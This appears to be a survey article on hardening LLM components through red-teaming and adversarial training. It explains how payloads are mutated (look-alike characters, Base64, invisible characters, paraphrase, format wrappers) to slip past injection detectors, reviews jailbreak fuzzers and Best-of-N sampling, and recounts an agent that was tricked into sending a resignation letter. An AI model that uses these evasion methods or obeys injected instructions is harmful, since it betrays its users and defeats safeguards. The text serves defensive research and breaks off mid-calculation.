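# Adversarial training and red-teaming during development: how well do mutated attacks harden LLM components?

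## LLM components, the attacks on them and the hardening loop

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, by hand or automatically, to find its failures before somebody else does. Adversarial training means training a machine-learning system on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Developers who build on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now combine the two before release. They write attacks, rewrite each one in many forms, and train on the versions that work.

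Adversarial training and red-teaming are both older than chatbots. Adversarial training developed in the 2010s around image classifiers, which could be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and that the team at first looked mainly for conventional security holes and ways to evade older classifiers.

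### An email agent and its attackers

For example, an assistant might manage a person's inbox. When the user asks for a summary of unread mail, an LLM calls a mail-search tool, the tool returns the messages, and the LLM writes the summary. The assistant can also send mail. An LLM that can call tools is an agent. A detector, which vendors also call a guard or guardrail, sits between the mail tool and the LLM. It is a separate classifier that scores each incoming message and holds back those that look like attacks. The LLM, the detector and the agent with its tools are all components, meaning parts of the application that someone can attack and the developer can retrain.

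The payload is the text or bytes an attacker supplies to cause unwanted behaviour. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model do something its developer forbids, such as writing a scam email. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user places the payload in data the model reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a prompt injection test on the company's browser agent. A planted email contained instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

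A central point of *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is that jailbreaks and injections require different behaviour from the model. It only has to refuse a jailbreak, but when it meets an injection, it has to ignore the payload and still use the rest of the inbox to finish the task. An agent that stops at every suspicious email would be safe from the attacker but would be useless to its owner because it wouldn't finish the task.

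An attack on the email agent must also get past several components in a row. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built a simulated assistant much like this one and invited the public to attack it. A submission won only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the detector let it through, and the model called the send-mail tool with the right arguments. These requirements conflict, since the emails that detectors caught triggered the tool call considerably more often than those they missed.

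### Why text in an email can act as an instruction

An LLM receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. For the email agent, that sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and whatever the mail tool returned. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write this as $y = M(\mathrm{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv}))$. The model $M$ takes the user's prompt $x_{user}$, the private data $d_{priv}$ and the attacker's text $x_{adv}$ together and produces one output $y$.

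The model's computation doesn't force it to treat tool output as data rather than instructions. Developers put markers around tool output and train the model to prioritize the user's words. But the markers are also just tokens, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, which a well-made payload can outweigh.

Ignoring every command in an email would not work either, because ordinary mail is full of them. A colleague might ask for files by Friday, for example, and the user may well want the agent to send them. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that text classifiers caught only 60–68% of attacks because they could not reliably tell legitimate requests in emails from malicious ones. Training against harmful content does not solve this problem, because forwarding a message is not harmful in itself. Developers also cannot count on a better model to solve it, since Shi and colleagues found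 that models that were better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack.

### The hardening loop

The loop begins with seed attacks, a modest set of payloads based on a list of outcomes the developer fears (for the email agent, leaked mail or deleted messages). Each payload is paired with the action it should trigger. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes human testers writing such a set and software then enlarging it. By December 2025 OpenAI had trained an LLM to search for injections on its own, and it found strategies that the company's human testers had not.

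Mutation turns one seed into many variants by changing the payload's form in ways meant to keep its effect. A mutation family is a group of changes of one kind, such as look-alike characters, paraphrase or format wrapping. Some variants will no longer work, so the developer has to run each one. A script plants the variant in a test inbox, sends the agent an ordinary request and records everything the agent does.

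A judge then decides from that record whether the attack succeeded. For an agent with tools, the judge can be a few lines of code. Shi and colleagues count a success only when Gemini, Google's model, calls the send function with the attacker's address as recipient and the private data in the body, not when it merely prints the text of such a call. Jailbreaks are harder to judge because somebody has to decide whether free text is harmful. Developers often use another LLM for this, though Bullwinkel and colleagues still use human experts in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they find LLM judges less reliable.

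Retraining updates the component's weights using the successful attacks and ordinary tasks without attacks. For agents, He and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, the developer records what the agent does with a clean inbox and trains it to take the same actions when the payload is present. In the second, the developer lets the agent act freely and rewards it only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. A detector needs only payloads labelled as attacks and harmless messages labelled as harmless.

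The developer then tests the retrained component on attacks kept out of training and measures the rates defined further on. Developers hold out different things, so reports of these tests need careful reading. Shi and colleagues divided 2,000 synthetic conversations into training, validation and test sets, tuned each payload on the training set and scored it on the test set. This shows whether a payload works in conversations it was not tuned on, but not whether a retrained model resists new kinds of payload. A study by He and colleagues comes closer to testing that resistance. They collected attacks on 560 pairs of user task and attacker task from one benchmark, then tested the hardened agents on 40 pairs from another, using three attack methods absent from training.

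In the last step, developers use the measurements to decide whether to release the current version or run another round of the loop. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the repeated rounds "break-fix cycles" and report that Microsoft used them on its Phi-3 models. OpenAI retrained its Atlas browser agent on attacks found by its automated attacker and shipped it to all Atlas users, but conceded in its post about the update that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings on an early snapshot can be obsolete once developers have added safeguards.

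### The objective behind adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is an input with its correct answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution such pairs come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker picks a change $\delta$ to the input from the set $S$ of allowed changes.

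The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which means finding the allowed change to each input that does the most damage. The developer then solves the outer minimum by choosing the weights that make this worst damage smallest on average. If the result is close to zero, almost no allowed attack fools the model, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

That promise depends on finding the true maximum. For images, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside $S$. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be shifted gradually in this way, so the hardening loop tries a finite list of mutations instead. The worst item on that list can't be worse than the worst item in all of $S$, so the loss that the developer reduces is a lower bound on the loss in the formula, and the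 gap between the two is unknown.

The set $S$ is the bigger problem. For images, a common choice lets each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after that, so the correct answer $y$ stays the same. Even this well-defined problem proved hard. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the model of Mądry and colleagues kept only 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Eight years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still considered robustness to small pixel changes largely unsolved.

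Sentences have no comparable ball around them. Deleting the word "not" changes only three letters but reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning and share hardly any words with the original. Rando and colleagues add the more basic objection that an image attack is interesting only if it starts from a real image, such as a photo of a cat, and stays close to it, whereas a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the input was. A jailbreaker has no original to stay close to, and a prompt injector can write the whole email. Researchers could still impose a limit, such as a prefix of fixed length, and Rando and colleagues see scientific value in such narrow problems, but real attackers would not respect the limit.

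In practice, each training method uses its own $S$. *MixAT* (2025) describes three candidates: all rephrasings of a prompt, all suffixes an attacker might append to it, and small shifts in the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens. Embedding shifts allow the same convenient mathematics as images, but a shifted embedding need not correspond to any text a person could type.

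### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, on which an attack works, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose a developer has ten test cases, each pairing a user task with one attacker goal, and makes 20 attempts on each. If 12 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over six test cases, the rate is 6% per attempt and 60% per test case.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that if independent attempts each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, that chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts, even though the attack has not improved. A count can also be too strict. *The Great Pretender* (2026) varies the number of repeat runs an attack must pass before it counts as a success, and the success rate can fall sharply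 as that number goes from one to ten, because attacks that succeeded by luck are no longer counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing rates counted in different ways to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and scored the same attack in different ways. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. An LLM judge that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Of the 50 replies they examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. A hardening loop with the keyword judge would have counted those as successful jailbreaks and trained on them.

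### Counting the cost to ordinary use

Attack success says nothing about harmless inputs, and a defence can look perfect by ruining them. A false positive is a harmless input that a detector flags as an attack, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Imagine 1,000 emails, ten of them attacks, and three detectors:

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 10) | Harmless emails flagged (of 990) | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) |
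|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 990 |
| Selective | 8 | 10 | 988 |

On a test made only of attacks, the first detector scores 100% and the selective one 80%, but in use the first leaves the agent with no mail to read. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the detector that does nothing scores highest. Real data are just as imbalanced. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase of LLMail-Inject cleared every stage, so a classifier that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time.

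Some real detectors are as extreme as the invented ones. In *LongPIBench* (2026), on a paper-reviewing task, three detectors missed no attacks but flagged every harmless input, while two others flagged nothing at all. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran detectors on the harmless output of simulated agent tools. PIGuard gave its highest attack score to a message confirming a password change. One flagged output is enough to block a task, so such errors add up. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs on one benchmark and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, so a low false positive rate on plain prose is weak evidence of a low rate in an agent. Liu therefore compares detectors by the share of attacks they catch when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

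For an agent, the matching measure is benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks it completes when nobody attacks. Retraining can reduce it sharply. In He et al., an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, initially completed 40.21% of 97 clean tasks. After it was trained to copy clean behaviour when one collection of attacks was present, it completed 15.46%. They also report utility under attack, the share of user tasks the agent completes while a payload is present.

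### Static, held-out and adaptive tests

A static attack is written beforehand and does not change in response to the defence. An attack is held out if the developer never trained on it, so a payload from an old public list can be both static and held out. An adaptive attack is developed against the finished defence. The attacker may know how the defence works and plan around it, or may query the agent repeatedly and rewrite the payload after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also grades attackers by whether they have access to the model's weights, its output probabilities or only the text it produces.

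Static lists of attacks make a defence look stronger than it is because they record what worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that only rearrange or annotate the agent's prompt. The static attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds because the tests used only static attacks. Adaptive tests take a lot of computation, though. Searches by He and colleagues made around 250 attempts per task pair, with further LLM calls to rewrite and score the payloads. That is practical for a final test on 40 pairs, but not for generating thousands of training attacks.

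## How payloads are mutated, from raw bytes to wording

Security researchers were mutating attacks before chatbots existed, and much of the method comes from work on malware that evades antivirus classifiers and database attacks that evade web filters. In both cases, a machine has to run the mutated payload, so researchers can execute it to check whether it still has its original effect.

### Malware that still runs

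Some malware detectors, such as MalConv, a common research example, are neural networks that read the raw bytes of a program file and score how malicious it looks. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) note that changing a single byte without regard to the others would probably make the whole file useless, so they used three kinds of change that preserve the program's behaviour. Instruction replacement swaps machine instructions for equivalent ones. Code displacement moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. Byte appending adds bytes to the end of the file that the processor never executes. An attacker who has the detector's weights can choose the permitted changes that lower the malware score.

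Lucas and colleagues started with a MalConv model that caught 96% of malware at a threshold allowing 0.1% false positives. They retrained it on batches that were half original files and half mutated ones. They then ran new attacks on each retrained detector, using 100 malicious programs kept out of training and up to 200 rounds of changes per program. The success rates below are the shares of mutated files that the detector scored as harmless.

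| Mutations used in retraining | Displacement succeeds | Replacement succeeds | Appending succeeds | Unmutated malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Displacement only | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

The displacement row is an average over several training settings, and the best setting cut displacement's success rate to 5%. Training on displacement also helped a good deal against instruction replacement, which manipulates code in a similar way, but appended bytes still worked about two times in three. Training on all three mutations also gave the detector some robustness to unfamiliar file changes, such as renamed sections. It classified 49% of those files correctly, compared with 23% for the original model.

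Random mutation was much less useful than guided mutation. When Lucas and colleagues trained on randomly chosen displacements, the attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 78%, whereas training on displacements chosen to mislead the detector reduced it to 13%. Training on random instruction replacements didn't help. These results are one reason for a hardening loop to select mutants by how well they work rather than train on thousands of random ones.

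The training attacks didn't have to be very strong. Detectors trained on attacks of one to ten rounds held up well against attacks of 200 rounds. Stronger training attacks could even make detectors worse. Adding longer runs of bytes to the end of the training files cut the share of ordinary malware caught from 96% to 17%.

Much of the computation in this training goes into keeping every mutated file working. In a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) dropped that requirement and overwrote bytes with misleading values even if this broke the file. The resulting detectors were on average 54% more robust than the adversarially trained ones and took 91% less computation to train. The best one kept the strongest attack's success rate below 20% while catching over 95% of ordinary malware. These results suggest that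 training examples don't have to run, although real attacks and the programs used in a fair test do.

Later results are mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies adversarial training to Magika, Google's file-type classifier. The training helped when the attacker could change around five bytes, but attacks still succeeded as that number grew, and stronger training made the classifier less accurate on ordinary files. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies detectors that keep adjusting as malware changes from month to month. Adversarial training on their initial data made them only marginally more robust to changes in the program file and severely worsened ordinary detection.

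*REPLICANT* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Classifiers hardened with its attacker also resisted an attacker not used in training, which the paper attributes to the diversity of the evasions collected. Not every study tests against an unseen attacker. *Phantomware* (2026) criticises an earlier detector, EXE-scanner, because its developers used the same attacks to build its training and test sets.

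### Database attacks that still run

Many websites insert what a visitor types into a query written in SQL, the standard database language. In an SQL injection, the visitor types a fragment of SQL that changes what the query does. A web application firewall inspects incoming requests and blocks those that look like attacks. This is difficult because the same SQL query can be written in many ways. The database ignores comments, extra spaces and keyword case, but changing any of these may cause a filter that matches text patterns to miss the attack.

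*WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Costa and colleagues, 2020) automated this kind of rewriting and got past every machine-learning filter it was tested against. But when *AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2024) ran the tool's output on real databases, half of the payloads no longer worked after four steps.

In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) used the same tool, WAF-A-MoLE, to harden ModSecurity, an open-source firewall with 62 hand-written rules for SQL injection. Experts had set the weight of each rule by hand, so the researchers first trained classifiers to learn the weights from data. They then mutated a share of the training attacks with WAF-A-MoLE and trained again. All detection rates given here are at a 1% false positive rate. On the first of two datasets, the best hand-weighted configuration caught 46% of mutated attacks. A random forest, which combines many decision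 trees, caught 64% before adversarial training and 85% after, while its detection of unmutated attacks stayed at 87%. The paper's headline figure of 85% more robustness is the relative increase in detection of mutated attacks, from 46% to 85%.

High detection rates did not always come from retraining. On the second dataset, a linear model with a limit on each rule's weight caught 98% of mutated attacks before it had trained on any mutants. Training on mutants raised that rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

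The test was tougher than a replay of old attacks, since the tool searched again for weaknesses in each retrained model, with up to 2,000 queries per attack. But it used the same seven kinds of rewrite that had produced the training mutants. Floris and colleagues also found that one linear model had moved weight away from rules that the mutations evaded, and towards rules that they could not evade or had set off by accident. The gain from the rules set off by accident is fragile, because a different rewriting tool would leave different traces, which the model might miss.

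Newer work still executes the payload. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) tests LLM-written attacks on ten web filters and on a validator that runs them in a database. According to *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026), studies of defences have rarely reported accuracy, speed and robustness together, although a deployable filter needs all three.

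### One letter, in bytes and in tokens

In an LLM application, a detector replaces the web filter and the LLM replaces the database. The payload is now text, which the computer stores as bytes and the LLM processes as tokens. A single harmless word can show how changing the bytes changes the tokens.

Replacing the Latin a in "garden" with the Cyrillic а leaves the word looking the same in most typefaces. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, gives the Latin letter the hexadecimal number 61 and the Cyrillic letter 430. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses one byte for basic Latin letters and two for Cyrillic letters.

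| Spelling | UTF-8 bytes in hexadecimal | Length |
|---|---|---|
| garden, all Latin | 67 61 72 64 65 6E | 6 bytes |
| gаrden, with Cyrillic а | 67 D0 B0 72 64 65 6E | 7 bytes |

Most readers would notice nothing, but a program searching for "garden" would not find the second spelling.

The effect on tokens is larger. *FUZZCODER* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes byte-level byte-pair encoding as standard practice for leading LLMs. Such a tokeniser starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces into longer ones. Which pieces it can join, and in what order, depends on which pairs were frequent in a large body of text. "Garden" is a common word, so its six bytes typically end up as one token or a few long ones. The bytes D0 and B0 are frequent neighbours in Russian text, so they will usually be joined too. But hardly any text has a Cyrillic а between a Latin g and r, so the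 tokeniser never joins the whole word. The word ends up as several short tokens, and where it breaks depends on the tokeniser.

The LLM therefore receives a different sequence of token numbers. It may still infer the word from context, because the web text it was trained on is full of typing errors and mixed alphabets. A small detector trained on clean text has seen fewer such examples to help it recognise the word.

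Fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it damaged input, flip bits without regard to what the bytes stand for. In "garden", the letter a is stored as the hexadecimal byte 61. Flipping one of its low bits can turn it into 63, the letter c, which makes the word "gcrden". Flipping its highest bit gives E1, which in UTF-8 marks the start of a three-byte character. The next byte, 72, cannot continue such a character, so the text is invalid. Software normally rejects invalid text or inserts a placeholder symbol before anything reaches the LLM. A byte mutation that does get through therefore reaches the LLM as a change of characters. Attachments such as PDFs and images are different, because another program reads their bytes first.

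### The mutation families

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks by how they work, drawing partly on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian model. They grouped altered characters, split words and rewording into one class, obfuscation. They think obfuscation succeeds because it moves a request far from the examples in the model's safety training. A developer who wants to generate variants would find it more practical to divide mutations more finely, by what each one changes.

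| Mutation family | Bytes | Tokens | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding, such as Base64 | Nearly all change | Many short, unusual tokens | Kept only if the model can decode it |
| Look-alike characters | A few change for each swapped letter | Affected words break up | Unchanged to the eye |
| Invisible characters | Extra bytes appear | Extra tokens appear and words break up | Unchanged to the eye |
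| Spacing and case | Few change | Words split or map to other tokens | Usually kept |
| Paraphrase | Most change | Ordinary tokens, differently chosen | Close, but can drift |
| Translation | Nearly all change | Ordinary tokens of another language | Close, if the model knows the language well |
| Format wrapper | The original stays and new bytes surround it | Mostly the same, in new surroundings | Same request in an apparently different role |

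The number of bytes a mutation changes is a poor guide to its effect. Capitalising a basic Latin letter changes one bit, yet writing a word in capitals can replace all its tokens. A paraphrase may share almost no bytes with the original and still consist of normal tokens. A program can look for odd characters and often undo them by normalising the input, but a good paraphrase leaves no such traces, so a detector has to recognise the text's intended effect.

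Re-encoded payloads are the hardest for a model to read. Base64, for example, writes any data with 64 printable characters and turns "garden" into "Z2FyZGVu". A model that has seen enough Base64 can decode this, but a weaker model can't, so the payload has no effect on it.

Invisible characters include zero-width spaces and marks that control how neighbouring letters connect. They have legitimate uses in Persian, several Indian scripts and emoji, so a detector cannot treat every one as a sign of attack. Unusual spacing and capitalisation are even more common in harmless text.

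A translated attack can keep its meaning and still fail. In some replies to Nguyen and colleagues, the model interpreted the words correctly but treated the request as a translation exercise and only put it back into English.

Format wrappers place the payload inside something else, such as a table, a quoted document, a block of code or a structured data file. The instruction's wording can stay the same, but the model now receives it as a field in a record or a comment in a program. If another program parses the file first, the wrapper also has to be well formed. *LLAMAFUZZ* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in software testing, random bit changes often corrupt structured formats such as XML.

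Developers can also combine families of mutations. Six families give 63 possible combinations, before counting the order in which they are applied. Order matters because a translation step may undo look-alike letters that an earlier step inserted. Losses also compound with each step. If each step leaves a payload working 84% of the time, independently of the others, only about half of payloads still work after four steps, which happens to match the loss Qu and colleagues measured for SQL rewriting.

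### Unfamiliar to the detector, readable to the model

A mutation is useful to an attacker only if it meets two conditions at once. Write $x$ for the payload, $m(x)$ for its mutated form, $D$ for the detector's score and $\tau$ for the threshold above which the detector blocks. The attacker needs

$$D(m(x)) < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad M(m(x)) \text{ still produces the unwanted behaviour,}$$

where $M$ is the model behind the detector. These conditions pull against each other. The more a mutation garbles the text, the less the detector recognises, but at some point the model can't follow it either. The entrants in LLMail-Inject faced a similar conflict between evading the detector and triggering the tool call.

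Mutated malware has to meet the same two conditions, but it runs on a processor instead of a model. Processors and databases follow fixed rules, so a researcher can know before running anything that an SQL comment of any length won't change a query's result. Text given to an LLM has no such guarantee, because every changed token enters the computation and can shift the output a little. An injection that works in eight out of ten runs might work in three or nine after a mutation. The developer has to run each mutant several times to measure its success rate, which may differ in the next version of the model.

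Qu and colleagues similarly argue that small character changes are acceptable in attacks on text classifiers, because people can still read the result, whereas an SQL payload must keep its exact function. An injection against an agent falls between the two, since the model only needs to understand the instruction, but the details it passes to a tool must be exact. If a mutation puts a Cyrillic letter into the attacker's email address, the stolen data will go to another address or to none, unless the model happens to correct the spelling. A mutation script for agents therefore has to leave addresses, file names and links unchanged.

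Attackers can exploit any form of writing that the model can read but the detector can't. Developers like detectors to be small because they run on every message. The model behind them is often many times larger and was trained on far more misspelt, mixed and foreign text. Making the model better at reading garbled text helps honest users who type badly, but it can also widen the gap between the model and the detector.

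This also affects which mutants belong in the training set. Malware detectors learned well from files that could no longer run, so a text detector might learn something from mutants that no model can read. That is a guess, and the risk is that a detector that learns to treat gibberish as an attack will also flag harmless gibberish.

### Training on text and training on bytes

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a detector, a small Russian and English language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on text altered in eight ways. These included swapped characters, inserted symbols, random capitals and transliteration (writing words from one alphabet in another). The researchers altered both harmful and harmless examples so that the detector would not flag text for odd spelling alone.

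The precaution only partly worked. On unaltered Russian requests, the detector flagged about 2% of the harmless ones and missed 5% of the harmful ones. On altered requests, both figures were about 13%, even though five of the eight alterations in the test had also been in the training. False positives were most frequent on text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, a common accident, where the detector flagged 26% of harmless requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a general detector about thirteen times larger, flagged 5% of the harmless altered requests and missed 15% of the harmful ones, for a slightly better overall score. Size and broad training may therefore partly substitute for training on mutations, though the two detectors differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

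All of this is character and text mutation. He et al. and OpenAI, who harden agents against prompt injection, also train on text. None of these three groups trains an LLM component on literal byte mutation. Others may have tried it, but the UTF-8 example suggests that components that accept only valid text would gain little from it.

In work on raw bytes, LLMs serve as the fuzzer, not as the component under attack. Yang and colleagues trained LLMs to mutate files in order to crash ordinary programs that read images, music or XML. The LLMs chose where to change bytes and which of twelve operations to apply, such as flipping a bit or overwriting a byte at random. Zhang and colleagues first converted binary files into hexadecimal text, so their LLM worked on characters that stand for bytes.

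## Repeated mutation as a search, and what extra attempts gain

The mutation families give a developer far more variants than anyone can afford to run, so something has to decide which one to try next. Software testers faced the same problem before LLMs existed. Their method, fuzzing, is a loop:

1. Pick a seed from a pool of inputs.
2. Mutate it.
3. Run the program on the mutant.
4. Score the result.
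5. Add the mutant to the pool if it scored well, and discard it otherwise.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The scoring step makes fuzzing more than guessing. Most mutated files don't crash the program, so a fuzzer that kept only those that did would have almost nothing to build on. Many fuzzers therefore also keep any file that makes the program run code no earlier input had reached, and mutate it next.

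An LLM gives no such signal, because it runs much the same code whatever text it receives. The fuzzer has to measure progress from the output, which for a jailbreak often shows only whether the attack succeeded. Attacks on agents can earn partial credit. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives a payload 0.4 points if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted and up to 0.6 more for the right arguments. The search can then improve on a payload that triggers the right call with a wrong value.

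### Fuzzing prompts instead of files

Yu and colleagues applied this loop to jailbreaks in 2023 with GPTFuzzer. Its seeds are jailbreak templates with an empty slot for a harmful question. In each round, GPTFuzzer uses a tree-search rule to pick a template, then applies one of five mutations at random. It puts every test question into the mutated template and sends the results to the target model. If a judge finds at least one success, GPTFuzzer adds the mutated template to the pool.

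Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, found GPTFuzzer's search wasteful because its templates kept breaking the same easy questions, and it tried each template on every question even when the template was plainly useless. Their version adds five mutations, drops a question once any template has broken it, and abandons a template that fails on the first tenth of the questions, taken in random order.

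TurboFuzzLLM also learns which mutation to choose. It keeps a table of values $Q[s,m]$, where $s$ is the original template from which the current one descends and $m$ is a mutation. After each round it updates the entry it used:

$$Q[s,m] \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q[s,m] + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a} Q[s,a]\Big)$$

The reward $r$ is the mutant's attack success rate on the questions. The learning rate $\alpha$, set at 0.4, determines how far one result moves the stored value. The last term, with $\gamma$ at 0.1, adds a little of the best value already recorded for that original template. TurboFuzzLLM picks a mutation at random with a probability that starts at 100% and falls to 20%, and otherwise favours mutations with high values. The random picks keep it from settling too early on whatever worked first. It chooses the template by a similar rule without $s$.

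Given 4,000 queries for 200 harmful questions, GPTFuzzer jailbroke GPT-4o on 28% of them and TurboFuzzLLM on 98%. Goel and colleagues then removed parts of TurboFuzzLLM one at a time. Removing the rule for abandoning weak templates lowered its success rate the most, to 31%. The rate was 54% without the new mutations and 75% when mutations were chosen at random.

They also ran one round of the hardening loop on Gemma 7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 1,171 successful attack prompts, each paired with a safe reply, and fuzzed it again with the same budget. The share of questions for which an attack succeeded fell from 100% to 26%, and the number of queries per success rose from 7 to 76. The test favoured the hardened model, though, because the same attacker had supplied the training data and some of the training attacks used the same 200 questions. The paper also gives no figure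 for harmless requests the model may have started to refuse.

### Blind, evolutionary and guided search

Searches differ in how much they use the results of earlier attempts. Blind random variation uses none of them and generates each mutant independently from the original payload. It needs no attacker model, and thousands of attempts can run in parallel.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of payloads, mutates and recombines those that score highest, and drops the rest, so useful changes accumulate. However, new payloads tend to resemble the ones they came from, and a poor set of seeds can limit the search.

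In tree search guided by a language model, an attacker LLM reads the target's reply and writes several new versions of the payload. An evaluator discards the weak versions, and the search continues from the rest. A single step can change the whole approach instead of a few words, but it takes several LLM calls.

Goel and colleagues collected published scores that allow a rough comparison. On Zephyr 7B, a lightly defended open model, the evolutionary method AutoDAN succeeded on 97.5% of the questions and the tree search TAP on 83.0%. These results show little about the value of searching, because asking directly also worked on 83.0%. On R2D2, a model with adversarial training, TAP still succeeded on 76.5%, but AutoDAN on only 10.5%. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks, which worked on just 5.2% of the questions, so it may have had few useful prompts to evolve. The methods did not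 have equal budgets, and all these models are now old.

Even an attacker with a fixed list of attacks can learn from results. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found that algorithms that learned which attack to try next consistently beat choosing at random.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 LLM agents, in eight teams, search for attacks together. Each agent made up to 20 attempts, and the agents posted notes for one another and looked up the best payloads found so far. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, the attacker tried to get the target to make one harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. The researchers switched off all defences outside the target model. Against Gemini 4 Argon, three weaker Gemini models broke none of the scenarios within 150 attempts. Argon attacking itself broke 13% within 150 attempts and 34% within the full 320.

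### Best-of-N and its power law

Any one random mutation is unlikely to work, but it is easy to try many. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered 159 harmful requests by scrambling letters, switching capitals and adding character noise. They sent up to 10,000 variants of each request and counted it as broken if any variant worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. Up to 100 variants per request broke 41% of them, and up to 10,000 broke 78%. On GPT-4o, up to 10,000 variants broke 89%.

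With 500 attempts either way, mutated requests broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 3.5 times as often as repeats of the plain request, and GPT-4o 22 times as often. Yet no particular mutation seemed responsible. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text variants again, they worked only about 30% of the time. A hardening loop that stores every successful variant will therefore store many that succeeded partly by chance.

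The success rate rose so regularly that Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to it:

$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N) = a N^{-b}$$

Here $\mathrm{ASR}(N)$ is the share of requests broken within $N$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. Once most requests have been broken, the left-hand side is close to the share still unbroken, so ten times as many attempts divide that share by $10^b$. The law predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts on text from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It tended to underestimate success on the models that were easiest to break.

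Simple disguises work much less often on newer models than on these. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote the prompt after a refusal.

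### From one attempt to a thousand

Suppose an email agent fails against a payload on 0.05% of attempts, or one in 2,000. By the formula for independent attempts that Nguyen and colleagues use, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.39.$$

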